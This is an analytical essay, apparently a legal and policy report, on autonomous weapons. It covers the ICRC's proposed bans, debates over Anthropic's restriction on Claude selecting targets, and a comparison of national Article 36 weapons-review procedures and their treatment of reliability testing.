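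Even after testing, a drone would make some errors that no trial predicted. An officer who relied on good evidence and took care has probably committed no crime when that happens. But the same is true of a careful soldier who kills a civilian by honest mistake, and few people think armies should therefore be barred from using soldiers. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, argued in a 2013 essay for the Hoover Institution that insisting on individual criminal liability could block machines that would reduce harm to civilians. The state can also be held responsible for the deaths.

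### Judgement

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets aside ethics and accountability to concentrate on what the law requires of an attacker. Its reasoning is roughly this:

1. An attacker must spare anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage.
2. Applying these rules takes judgement about context and values that nobody can reduce to a formula.
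3. An autonomous weapon strikes whatever matches a target profile, which is a formula of that kind.
4. A human must therefore make the judgement, and has to make it before switching the weapon on.

The ICRC gives three examples. To a sensor, a soldier who puts down his rifle and raises his hands may look much like one who is about to raise his rifle to his shoulder. France and Belgium regard a white flag as a surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target while the theft lasts.

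Judging in advance whether a strike will be lawful is difficult because the user does not know what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. The user therefore must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the weapon's targets and on the area and time of its use.

The weakest part of the argument is its description of the machine. "Fixed profile" fairly describes a munition that homes in on radar signals, but a frontier model can interpret a whole scene and infer what the people in it are probably doing. The ICRC asserts that only humans can reliably assess the context of a surrender. Trials could test this by comparing a model's answers with those of frightened, exhausted troops, because a soldier either meant to surrender or did not. If the model did better, that would show that this half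 of the argument was about reliability.

Proportionality is much harder to test. Suppose that destroying a bridge would delay an enemy brigade by a day and probably kill ten civilians. Experienced commanders might disagree about whether those deaths would be excessive, and nothing they learn later would settle who was right. An engineer could measure how often a model agrees with a panel of commanders, but not how often it is correct, so there is no failure rate. The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists make a similar point when they call such judgements "prudential" rather than pattern matching. The lack of a verifiable answer is probably the best reason to leave some decisions to people whatever the test results.

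But this argument covers fewer weapons than it first appears to. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the laws of war, replied to critics in 2013 that a weapon is not unlawful in itself just because it cannot weigh civilian lives. A commander can use it where there are no civilians, such as against warships far from shipping lanes or tanks in remote desert.

### What the ICRC would ban

The ICRC largely accepts Schmitt's point. It wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. One of its experts stressed in August that it was not calling for a ban on all of them, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

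The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as unpredictable ones, meaning those whose users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain how they work and what they will do. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a treaty clause against developing or using systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or systems with a target profile that represents people in some other way. The draft then under discussion at the UN already had a rule against weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit, but no ban on weapons that target people.

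All other autonomous weapons would be legal under strict conditions:

- They could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, missiles and warships, and not a bus or hotel that soldiers happen to be using.
- They could operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, with limits on the area, the time and the number of attacks.
- A human would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time, as far as feasible. Otherwise they would need a way to destroy or disable themselves.

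A drone that used Claude to choose its targets would probably fall under the first ban today. The ICRC lists machine learning among the likely causes of unpredictability, and the US government has called Claude a black box. A high score in trials alone would not lift the ban, because the user must also be able to explain the weapon's behaviour. But research that showed people why a model had picked a target might eventually meet that requirement.

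The ICRC gives both a practical and an ethical reason for banning autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law, a prediction that might prove wrong as models improve. It also considers them ethically unacceptable, an objection that would stand however well the models performed. Its main precedent is landmines. States tried to regulate anti-personnel mines in 1980 and again in 1996, and most then banned them altogether in 1997 but left anti-vehicle mines legal.

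This is a workable place to draw a line, but it does not follow from the dignity argument, because the crew of a tank are as human as soldiers on foot. The ICRC treats them differently because a tank is easier to recognise and remains a military target from one hour to the next, whereas a person can go from fighter to casualty in seconds.

### If machines err less than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion or a desire for revenge. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Heyns conceded that robots would not act out of panic or spite.

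If soldiers clearing a town would kill twenty civilians and autonomous drones would kill five, a government that left the drones at home would be choosing fifteen more deaths. It would have to tell the victims' families that having a human make the decision mattered more. Anderson and Waxman expected many people to accept machines that drive cars or perform surgery because they make fewer mistakes than humans. Those people may find the government's explanation unconvincing.

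The law may also support using the drones. When choosing weapons, an attacker must take all feasible precautions to minimise harm to civilians. The ICRC infers that a commander may sometimes have to prefer a weapon that lets a human step in. But the rule is meant to reduce harm, so it would seem to require using the autonomous weapon if that weapon harmed fewer civilians. Schmitt warned that a ban could deprive commanders of a weapon that would spare civilians.

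Arkin supported a moratorium on armies using these robots until the robots could meet the legal standard, and opposed a permanent ban. That is close to Anthropic's stated position, except that Arkin also offered a threshold, which is that the robots do better than human soldiers.

His argument is weakest where it infers that fewer errors per attack would mean fewer deaths in a war. Drones that are cheap and risk no soldiers' lives may tempt an army to attack more often. If they killed half as many civilians per attack but the army attacked four times as often, civilian deaths would double. A fault in a model could also affect every drone that runs on it, while tired soldiers don't all make the same mistake at once.

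Unaided soldiers may also be the wrong comparison, because the same model could pick out targets for a person to approve. If that arrangement killed three civilians in the town instead of five, Arkin's reasoning would favour keeping the person. But the arrangement might not do so well. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?*, cite a decade of research suggesting that people exercise less moral agency when they work with an AI that seems to know better. The person also can't approve targets when an enemy jams the radio link.

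Some dangers grow as the weapons become more reliable. The Decoder reports that in his January 2026 essay Amodei worried chiefly about too few "fingers on the button", meaning that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He told CBS News that this was an "oversight question", separate from reliability. Drones that worked perfectly would obey an order to fire on a crowd of protesters, which soldiers can refuse. No number of successful trials would resolve this objection, and it doesn't depend on disputed claims about what machines understand. Laws on who may command such an army, and who can stop them, might resolve it.

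### The risk of resting the case on unreliability

Opponents of autonomous weapons have a reason to talk about reliability, because even generals who care little for arguments about dignity don't want a drone that attacks their own side. But if models improve enough, those generals will have no reason left to object, and the opponents will have to rely on a principle they had kept in the background.

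Four days after Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, Dorsey and colleagues criticized Anthropic for objecting mainly to the technology's current shortcomings. They wrote that Anthropic was "leaving the door relatively wide open" to the idea that the technology might one day be good enough. They thought this drew attention away from deeper problems with using AI to choose targets, especially human ones. A joint statement published by Amnesty International USA quotes Amodei on unreliability, but its signatories say their concerns are "not limited to the errors" such systems might make.

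Amodei has not replied to these critics by name, but he has answered their point in interviews. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic is "not categorically against fully autonomous weapons", and he told CBS News that "the reliability is not there yet". If he means this, he deliberately left open the possibility of ending the restriction.

The criticism applies better to people who praised Anthropic for a principle it had not stated. *Anthropic's line in the sand*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), took the refusal as a sign that the company recognises the need for meaningful human control over lethal force. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) called the company's stance "principled". Supporters who hold that view could end up opposing Anthropic as soon as it judges a model ready. The Catholic scholars avoided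 this problem by stating their disagreement in the same brief that supported the company.

A writer in Small Wars Journal called Anthropic's position "not a coherent ethical framework", because the company supports a large bombing campaign yet refuses autonomous targeting. That seems unfair, since there is no contradiction in helping with tasks a model does well and refusing those it does badly.

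Waiting for the technology to improve also makes a permanent ban harder to get. The ICRC observes that bans have worked best when states agreed them before a weapon reached the battlefield, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995. An army that has just proved that its drones work will be reluctant to give them up, so a restriction that lasts until the weapon is reliable would end when a permanent ban was hardest to get.

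A company with both kinds of objection could write two restrictions, one that permanently bars its models from selecting people as targets and one that bars them from selecting ships or radars until trials show that they can do it reliably. Anthropic's single restriction covers both kinds of target, so nobody can tell whether evidence that Claude recognises warships would bring the company any closer to letting it select people.

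## What national weapons reviews examine and what evidence they require

If good test results are to end a restriction, officials must be able to judge the tests. A few governments already have people who review new weapons, at least for legality. Sweden and the United States introduced formal legal reviews in 1974, three years before states adopted Article 36, and the Netherlands set up its review commission in 1978. It is not clear that these procedures require enough evidence to be worth copying.

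Most states have no known procedure for reviewing new weapons. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) counted 12 to 15 states with a known procedure among the 174 then party to Additional Protocol I. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a count of fewer than 20. Experts from eight states compared methods in Sydney in April 2024, and the report of their meeting, *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders and colleagues, 2024), describes the practice as "far from universal".

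The fullest comparison is the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen 2017), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It describes nine states' review procedures using the governments' own answers to a questionnaire, so it is better evidence of the rules than of how strictly officials apply them.

### One drone from request to approval

In the Netherlands, a review of the earlier example, the small armed drone that picks out armoured vehicles, starts when the service that wants the drone sends a request to the commission's secretary. In Belgium, the person in charge of the project must notify the head of the defence ministry's legal department as soon as possible. If that official examines a device closely and decides it is not a weapon, means or method of warfare, it does not go to the Belgian commission.

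Norway prefers to start its weapons review while the project is still a concept, and Switzerland starts when officials draft the specifications. Australia's Department of Defence instructs staff to involve its lawyers at every formal decision gate, according to internal rules it released under freedom of information law. Starting early helps because a design is easier to change on paper. A lawyer who wants a drone to shut itself down after twenty minutes will probably get that feature if the engineers have not yet built anything.

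The reviewers then need documents about the weapon, which Germany lists most precisely. German reviewers usually receive a full technical description that covers the weapon's intended use, its actual effects, its reliability and any risks that remain when soldiers use it as intended. They also receive medical opinions on the wounds it causes, where relevant, and an account of its environmental effects. For the drone, the engineers would presumably have to report how often the model chose the wrong object in each kind of terrain.

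Reviewers seldom run the tests themselves. Belgium's commission may run its own if it thinks them necessary and possible. Sweden's commission relies on test results from the agency that requested the review, but can demand more information if the results are hard to interpret or fall short of scientific standards. The Dutch commission can ask the service, the manufacturer or a research institute to run further tests, and can set the requirements for the manufacturer's tests.

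National reviewers consider broadly the same legal questions as the ICRC's guide. Norwegian reviewers also look at ethical concerns, the choice of manufacturer and possible trouble with allies who have different legal obligations. Belgian, Swedish and British reviewers also consider human rights law, though American reviewers usually don't.

These questions mostly leave out the rules that govern a particular attack. Damian Copeland, a colonel and lawyer in the Australian Defence Force, explains in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024) that a traditional review establishes whether a weapon can be used lawfully and leaves commanders responsible for using it that way. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm and take precautions. That division works for a rifle but less well for the drone, because the drone's model does some of the distinguishing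 between soldiers and civilians.

At the end of a review, the Dutch commission can recommend approval, approval with conditions, or rejection. Sweden's commission can withhold approval and encourage the agency to change the design or limit the weapon's use. In the United States, the reviewing lawyer generally cannot impose conditions alone, but may advise that troops need particular training or rules of engagement.

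To show how conditions might work for an autonomous weapon, Buchan describes a driverless vehicle with a machine gun. The vehicle distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that reflects those results. The checklist only helps if it reaches the people who launch the weapon. Some participants at an earlier Sydney meeting, in 2023, thought that users and their legal advisers needed to know the conditions for which reviewers had cleared the weapon.

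Approval may not be permanent. Norway reviews existing weapons again when it takes on new legal obligations. The Dutch commission can require a new review after a set time as a condition of approval, and it extensively rewrote one of its opinions in 2015. According to a 2016 post by the ICRC, a new accessory can trigger another review in Belgium if it changes the weapon's function.

The table compares the nine states in the compendium with Australia. Most entries describe practice in 2017, and some details may have changed since. A dash means the published accounts give no rule, though reviewers may still consider the matter.

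| State | Who reviews | Does the finding bind? | Whose test data | Is reliability considered? | What reopens a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Commission in the defence ministry | No, but the chief of defence usually follows it | Manufacturer's description, other states' tests, sometimes its own | – | New information, or a modification that alters function |
| Germany | Steering group in the defence ministry | Yes, unless someone overrules it | Tests during procurement, industry data, outside experts | Yes, the file normally includes a statement on it | Significant modification |
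| Netherlands | Commission chaired by the chief of defence | Yes, once the minister approves | Manufacturer's, with extra tests where possible | Not usually, but it can be if data are available | A request, the commission's own initiative, or a set date |
| New Zealand | Director of Defence Legal Services | Yes, with no appeal | Mostly the acquisition team's, plus published studies | – | – |
| Norway | Committee under the chief of defence | No, but it carries weight | – | – | Significant change of circumstances, or new legal obligations |
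| Sweden | Independent delegation chosen by the government | No | The agency that requests the review | – | Planned modification |
| Switzerland | Law of Armed Conflict Section in the defence ministry | In effect, since a purchase needs a positive legal finding | Manufacturer's, with Swiss tests if necessary | – | A change in performance or intended use |
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers at a defence ministry centre | – | Manufacturer's and armed forces', sometimes extra tests | – | Any change in use or capability |
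| United States | Authorised lawyers, mainly in the military departments | A purchase must meet the legal requirements | Depends on the legal question | No general rule in the legal review | Depends on the extent of the modification |
| Australia | Defence Legal | Review is compulsory before service | – | Yes, in an added step for new technology | Material modification |

More independent reviewers do not necessarily have more authority in these procedures. Sweden's delegation is the most independent of the ten bodies, but its decisions are not binding, and an agency that disagrees with one can appeal to the government. New Zealand's director of legal services works inside the defence force but can stop a weapon. A body that decided when an AI restriction should lapse would need to be as independent of the buyer as the Swedish delegation and have as much authority as the New Zealand director.

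Germany appears to have strengthened its reviews. In 2015, Boulanin described the steering group's findings as non-binding recommendations. The ministry issued a new regulation in 2016, and by 2017 the findings were binding unless overruled. Germany's decision to buy a weapon still does not depend on the findings alone, since it also weighs political, military and financial considerations.

### Reliability as a legal question

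The Dutch and German entries differ most on reliability, which is also the point that matters most for AI restrictions. The Dutch commission does not usually treat reliability as part of an Article 36 review, although it can consider it if someone provides relevant data. Germany normally requires a statement on reliability in every file.

The Dutch government's reason for its approach is that officials already treat reliability as critical when they buy a weapon, because the safety of Dutch personnel is paramount and a very tight budget forces them to choose carefully. This is sensible for a hand grenade. A grenade that explodes too early kills the soldier holding it, so buyers have a strong reason to test the fuse, and a lawyer who tested it again would add little.

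That reason does not apply to a weapon that recognises its own targets. If the drone mistakes a bus for a tank, no Dutch soldier is hurt and the ministry may not lose any money, so the buyer's two motives would do little to prevent the mistake. Boulanin points out that with a rifle the user determines whether the target is lawful, whereas with an automated weapon this depends mainly on how well the system works. He therefore considers it essential for the review to establish that the weapon recognises targets accurately and reliably where the army will use it.

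A buyer and a lawyer may also want different numbers from the same trial. Suppose the drone flies over a road with 10 tanks and 90 civilian vehicles, attacks nine of the tanks, and mistakes one civilian vehicle in ten for a tank. The buyer could fairly report that the drone finds 90 per cent of enemy armour, but the lawyer would want to know that half of its 18 attacks were on civilian vehicles. Making the model attack more readily might raise the buyer's figure to 100 per cent and make the lawyer's worse. Good procurement tests could supply both figures, but only if somebody asks for the lawyer's.

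The Dutch commission considers any targeting concerns that a weapon itself raises, and these are likely to lead to conditions on its use. The head of the organisation that buys the equipment also sits on the commission. A Dutch review of the drone might therefore examine its recognition errors closely, but the procedure, as the government described it in 2017, does not require anyone to include them in the file.

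Germany's rule is better, but while it requires a statement, the published procedure sets no maximum failure rate, so an official could satisfy it by honestly reporting a poor figure. Another German criterion may be more demanding in practice. The armed forces' adoption of a weapon ultimately depends on there being a "sufficiently broad range of meaningful operational scenarios" in which they could use it lawfully. A drone that could be used lawfully only over empty desert might fail that test in an army that expects to fight in Europe, however well it performs in the desert.

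Anthropic could adopt this idea by listing the tasks for which customers want an autonomous weapon and counting how many a model can do well enough. The result would be more useful than a single score.

The United States keeps most questions of reliability outside the legal review. Its defence department told SIPRI that it tests weapons because this is prudent military practice, and generally not because it believes international law requires it. The department also holds that most targeting issues do not determine whether a weapon is lawful, because they depend on the facts of an operation. Inherently indiscriminate weapons are still illegal, so a lawyer could reject a drone so unreliable that it fell into that category. For less serious failures, the main safeguards are the tests and the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

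The most definite failure rate in the compendium comes from American policy rather than a legal finding. Under a 2008 policy on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, the armed forces were to use only those that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded across the intended environments after 2018. A government can set a numerical limit like this when a failure is easy to define and count, as an unexploded bomblet is. But the policy was weak, because the Pentagon could drop the deadline, as it did in November 2017.

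Boulanin doubts that one accuracy threshold could suit every autonomous weapon. He asks whether a recognition system should be right 100 per cent of the time or whether 80 per cent might be enough, and concludes that the answer depends on the target, the weapon's effects and the surroundings. This is convincing, but it lets a reviewer choose the threshold after seeing the trial results, when a ministry that has paid for the weapon will want a lenient one. Setting a threshold for each kind of use before the trials would be safer.

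Good results on a test range may still be misleading. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that a weapon's reliability depends on who uses it and in what circumstances, and that people using the autonomous weapon should be compared with people using older ones. A review that followed this argument would give the drone to ordinary troops and conventional weapons to a similar unit, then compare how often each hit the wrong target. None of the ten published procedures is known to require such a trial.

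### Other signs of rigour

Reviewers trust manufacturers more on facts than on law. The Dutch commission always reaches its own view on whether a weapon is lawful, even if the manufacturer gives an assurance that it is. But it may accept the manufacturer's technical data without new tests, depending on the weapon and on past experience with the company. It at least checks the data against public sources. This may be adequate for an artillery shell, since other armies have often fired the same shell for years. A newly trained model has no such record, and the company that made it may hold most of the test results.

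Countries differ in how much they rely on other governments' weapons reviews. According to the UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016), Britain conducts its own review even when another state's forces already use the equipment. The Dutch commission may accept a foreign government's assessment as an assurance if that government explains its reasoning or has earned the commission's trust. British practice is closer to the ICRC's guide, under which a purchasing state should not rely on another state's evaluation. The British approach also makes more practical sense for an AI model, because a model that one army cleared for desert warfare might encounter quite different vehicles, roads and weather when another army uses it.

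National review bodies draw on more than legal expertise, although critics sometimes complain that they consist largely of lawyers. The complaint fits Britain, where military lawyers conduct the reviews and another lawyer reads each one, though they consult scientists, doctors and engineers. It fits Belgium less well, since the six permanent members of its review body include a military doctor and an adviser on research and technology. Sweden's delegation has medical, military and arms technology experts. Any of these bodies may still lack someone who understands machine learning.

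Sweden conducted only two or three reviews a year when it answered SIPRI's questionnaire. That could mean that reviewers gave each weapon plenty of attention, or just that Sweden was buying few new ones. Either way, a body with that workload would struggle to examine every new version of a frontier model without more staff or a quicker way to recognise harmless updates.

Dutch reviewers have approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions, and those conditions bind the whole of the armed forces. The commission may still approve nearly every request, so the conditions alone do not show that it is strict. The share of refusals is hard to know, because the commission warns the requesting service early when a decision is likely to be unfavorable, and the service can then withdraw its request or propose a different weapon. For the same reason, a low number of formal rejections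 would not prove that the commission is lenient.

Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand can speed up a review for urgent operational needs, though a Dutch service must justify its request. If Belgium's commission cannot meet in time, legal advisers may do the assessment instead, for example when troops abroad need to borrow another country's ammunition. The United States has no fast-track legal review, and weapons bought through its accelerated purchasing routes still need an ordinary one.

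A quick legal answer is reasonable for borrowed rifle ammunition, which any competent adviser can recognise. It is much riskier for a model-driven weapon, because reviewing one takes more time for trials than for legal research. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), the lawyers Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja worry that states want to buy military AI faster while its reliability takes longer to assess.

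Limiting a review to a weapon's normal or expected use keeps the work manageable, but defining "expected" too narrowly could exclude the most likely failures. Buchan warns that an enemy could disguise a school bus so that a drone mistakes it for a military transport. This would not be misuse by the drone's owner, and an enemy would probably try something like it in a war. A review should therefore count deception, jamming and bad weather as normal conditions. New Zealand's rule, which covers all likely operational environments, seems broad enough to include them.

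### Models that nobody can fully explain

A successful trial is harder to interpret when nobody can say why the weapon succeeded. If every tank in the drone's trials stood on sand and every bus on tarmac, the model might have learned to recognise sand. It would then score almost perfectly in the trials but mistake a bus in the desert for a tank. Buchan warns that without a sound technical explanation, a system's record of distinguishing civilians from combatants may be "more luck than judgement".

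One scholar proposes that technical experts should have to satisfy the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewers may have to confine it to defence or to stable environments, or require direct human control throughout. If none of those conditions is adequate, they may reject it. This would bring legal review closer to Anthropic's restriction, because doubt about the weapon would be a reason to restrict or reject it. Article 36 itself, however, does not state a burden of proof.

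Boulanin suggests that tests should establish that a drone performs as intended in normal conditions and that its critical functions fail no more often than the required or acceptable level. Tests should also show that trained operators can understand the drone, see its status and override it. The drone should be protected against tampering, and reviewers should be able to foresee what would happen after a malfunction or cyberattack.

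To find this out, engineers have to check the sensors and software separately, then test the whole weapon. If the drone depends on satellites or ground radar, they may also need to simulate the failure of each. This is expensive, and Boulanin thought in 2015 that few states could afford it. He suggested sharing the costs within alliances, using computer simulations, or paying the manufacturer to run tests to an agreed standard, ideally with a government adviser present. Paying the manufacturer saves money but leaves much of the work to the seller.

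Copeland proposes a change to the legal review itself. He would keep the traditional steps and add a "functional review" of the software that performs targeting tasks. For the drone, it might go roughly like this:

1. The reviewers identify the rules that govern the task, above all the duty to distinguish military objectives from civilian objects.
2. They decide what standard of performance those rules require.
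3. They define the places and circumstances in which the army will use the drone, and obtain data on how the model performs there.
4. They assess the legal risk in each setting, using scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations.
5. They decide how much human control the drone needs and confirm who is responsible for it.
6. They identify any problems of reliability, predictability or explanation that create a legal risk.

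This suits a model much better than the traditional review does, because it examines how the weapon chooses its targets. It also makes reliability part of the legal process, which the Dutch procedure usually does not. The second step, where a maximum failure rate would be set, is the difficult one, and Copeland does not propose a rate.

Australia included the functional step in a revised guide and planned to test it over the 12 to 24 months from March 2024. It does not appear to have published the results. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) extends responsible use to "all stages of the technology lifecycle". This is consistent with the approach but does not show how well it worked.

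### Weapons that change after approval

Reviewers also disagree about how often a weapon should be reviewed. Copeland wants reviews to continue throughout a weapon's life. Lawyers would tell designers what the law requires, decide before the weapon enters service whether it is lawful, and then monitor whether it remains so. Buchan thinks that Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. An army that made a drone lighter to save fuel would not need a new review, but one that modified its network-defence software to attack enemy networks would.

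Buchan's examples are easy because one leaves the weapon's function unchanged and the other clearly changes it. A new version of a frontier model falls between them. The drone still hunts tanks, but the new model may confuse tanks with combine harvesters where the old one did not. If reviewers asked only whether the weapon still did the same job, they could let a worse model through. Switzerland's rule handles this case better because it applies whenever a modification alters a weapon's performance. Britain's rule, which covers any change in use or capability, should apply too.

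The problem is worse if a weapon learns during operations. A review after each mission would come too late for anyone the weapon had wrongly attacked. Reviewers could approve a fixed version and forbid it to learn in the field, or approve limits within which it may change. A fixed version is safer but may be easier to fool, because an enemy who discovers a trick can keep using it until the next update. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), suggests looking for guidance in reviews of cyber weapons, which also change over time.

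Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, add that armed forces increasingly buy AI as a service, which the vendor updates and retrains while it is in use. A review that ends when the contract is signed would miss these changes. The paper also notes that companies hold much of the information a reviewer needs, and may withhold it to protect trade secrets or avoid liability. The state is still legally required to do the review but may lack the information to do it. An army could reduce this problem with a contract that requires the vendor to provide access to test data and notice of every update.

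However, more data cannot fill gaps in the law. Goussac and Liivoja call legal review a procedural mechanism. It applies existing rules and cannot settle how much human involvement the law should require or which uses should be off-limits. It also seems unable to settle what failure rate is acceptable, so each reviewer has to improvise a limit until a legislature, treaty or ministry sets one.

Governments have made limited progress on common standards. When UN experts discussed autonomous weapons in 2023, the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2023) linked predictability and reliability to legal compliance. It also supported Swiss and Irish requests to remove the words "seek to" from the passage on legal reviews. The consensus report, as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*, still says that reviews "must seek to assess" whether such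 weapons are capable of compliance, which is a weaker duty than having to assess it.

*Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a third expert meeting, held in Geneva in March 2025, at which governments presented their national practices. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026) called for a process to develop common good practices on testing, legal reviews, auditing and what happens after an operation. Shared methods would make it harder for a ministry to choose the easiest test, but somebody would still need to enforce them.

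### Whether a general-purpose model is a weapon

All of this assumes that a model is reviewed. Nobody would call Claude a weapon for writing code and summarising documents. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, gave a talk on large language models and Article 36, according to the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference Materials* (2023), but states have not agreed on whether such models need review. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, regards the article as broad and flexible but limited by how states interpret it. Whether a model is reviewed therefore depends largely on how each state defines a weapon.

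The easiest case is a model that runs inside the drone and chooses what to attack. Buchan asks whether a component is an integral element of the weapon. He treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because it runs without a break from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. The Netherlands and Switzerland apply similar reasoning and would consider a missile's targeting sensor when reviewing the missile. By the same reasoning, a reviewer would have to examine Claude as part of the drone, even though the same model is used elsewhere for customer service.

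A model that suggests targets to people is harder to classify. Article 36 covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons, and many lawyers understand "means" as equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack but is not itself a weapon. Buchan applies this definition to Israeli software used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected militants, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Humans make the final decisions, but he considers all three to be means of warfare because they inform the choice of targets. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not qualify.

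United States policy is narrower, requiring reviews of weapons and weapon systems but not of means of warfare in general. The Army's definition of a weapon system, as SIPRI recorded it, includes only components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". A model that ranks targets for an officer to approve could therefore influence thousands of attacks without a formal weapons review. Military lawyers may still advise on how commanders use it, and in practice they often review new methods of warfare. But the compulsory review would not cover this kind of work, which American forces reportedly already do with Claude.

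Goussac and Liivoja find another basis for a duty to review weapons in Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect the laws of war and ensure respect for them. They argue that a state which fields military AI without checking whether it can be used lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. The United States is a party to those conventions, and the duty is not confined to new weapons or to the period before use. Buchan agrees that Article 1 requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but thinks the duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, which applies from the time a state first studies a weapon and covers all the international law that binds the state. The American government says it reviews weapons as a matter of policy, so it may not accept either reading of Article 1.

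Germany's approach to equipment with both civilian and military uses is probably the most practical. Its reviewers may examine such equipment, case by case, if its intended use clearly contributes to warfare. Buchan similarly argues that surveillance software developed for the police needs a review once a state decides that it would be useful in a war. On this view, officials would review each military use of Claude that affected targeting, without having to classify the model in the abstract or review its use for drafting memos.

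But these procedures depend on someone noticing that a new use has begun. When a state buys a drone, a project manager has to notify the lawyers. A general-purpose model may already be on the ministry's network for office work, and an intelligence unit could start using it to rank targets without buying anything. Under the Dutch procedure, for example, a review begins when a service that wants to procure or introduce a weapon requests one, and the intelligence unit might not think to do so. A state could close this gap by treating the first use of a model for targeting as the adoption of a new means of warfare, and by requiring the unit's commander to report it beforehand.

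## What outsiders can learn about weapons reviews

Even when a ministry reviews a new weapon, the public may never hear of it. Article 36 requires a state to decide whether the weapon would be unlawful, but not to disclose its decision. No international body checks compliance, according to the campaign group Article 36.

According to the ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons*, an account of a 2016 meeting, other parties to the Protocol may ask a state about its review procedure. A government that asked Sweden how it reviews drones could expect an answer, but Sweden could decline to say whether a particular drone had passed. The Protocol gives journalists and citizens no right to ask about procedures or results.

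### How many states hold reviews

This secrecy makes it hard even to count the states that hold reviews. Boulanin found 12 to 15 in 2015. A year later, an ICRC legal adviser put the number at 15 to 20, while the NGO Article 36 wrote "less than thirty". Buchan gives a figure of fewer than 20 in 2026, but it comes from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), and nobody seems to have published a newer count.

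Published accounts name at least 13 states with procedures for reviewing new weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023) lists Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. Britain, New Zealand and Switzerland described their procedures to SIPRI, and Buchan adds Israel. The United States and Israel never joined the Protocol, which leaves 11 of its more than 170 parties, or about one in sixteen. Even if the true number were 20, roughly nine in ten parties would have no procedure known to outsiders.

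These numbers are probably too low, because a state can review its weapons without announcing it. Even so, such low numbers matter for autonomous weapons. In 2019, Australia and New Zealand were the only Asia-Pacific states on record as holding reviews, in a region that also includes China, Japan and South Korea. Russia is a party to the Protocol, so it should have reviewed its V2U drone, which can reportedly attack without a radio link. It does not appear to have disclosed any such review.

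### Whether the duty binds every state

Lawyers disagree about whether states outside the Protocol must review their weapons. Those states would have to if the duty were part of customary law, which binds all states. A rule becomes customary law when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it.

The argument that Article 36 is customary law starts from the number of states that have joined the Protocol. International courts have sometimes treated very wide participation in a treaty as evidence that its rules bind all states, and the case is stronger when an earlier treaty contained a similar rule. Buchan notes that states had already agreed to a form of legal review in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive bullets. Some specialists think customary law contains a narrower duty than Article 36 does, a view reflected in a manual on air and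 missile warfare.

Natalia Jevglevskaja has made the fullest argument against this view. She looked for extensive and nearly uniform practice of reviewing weapons from the earliest stage of acquisition, by states that thought the law required it, and did not find it. She also found too little support for a weaker rule that states must review a weapon at some point before fielding it.

States outside the Protocol are especially important evidence of custom, because a party that reviews its weapons may only be doing what the treaty requires. Buchan found only two outside states that hold reviews, Israel and the United States, and neither helps the case for custom. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that its weapons are lawful, but does not call them a customary duty. The United States told SIPRI that reviews are a "best practice" and that custom does not require them.

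Jevglevskaja seems to be right, at least on the public evidence. Public evidence matters because customary law grows out of what states do and say in front of one another. If forty governments quietly reviewed every new weapon, their practice would do little to establish a general duty until they talked about it. States that want the rule to bind everyone therefore have a good reason to be more open about their own reviews.

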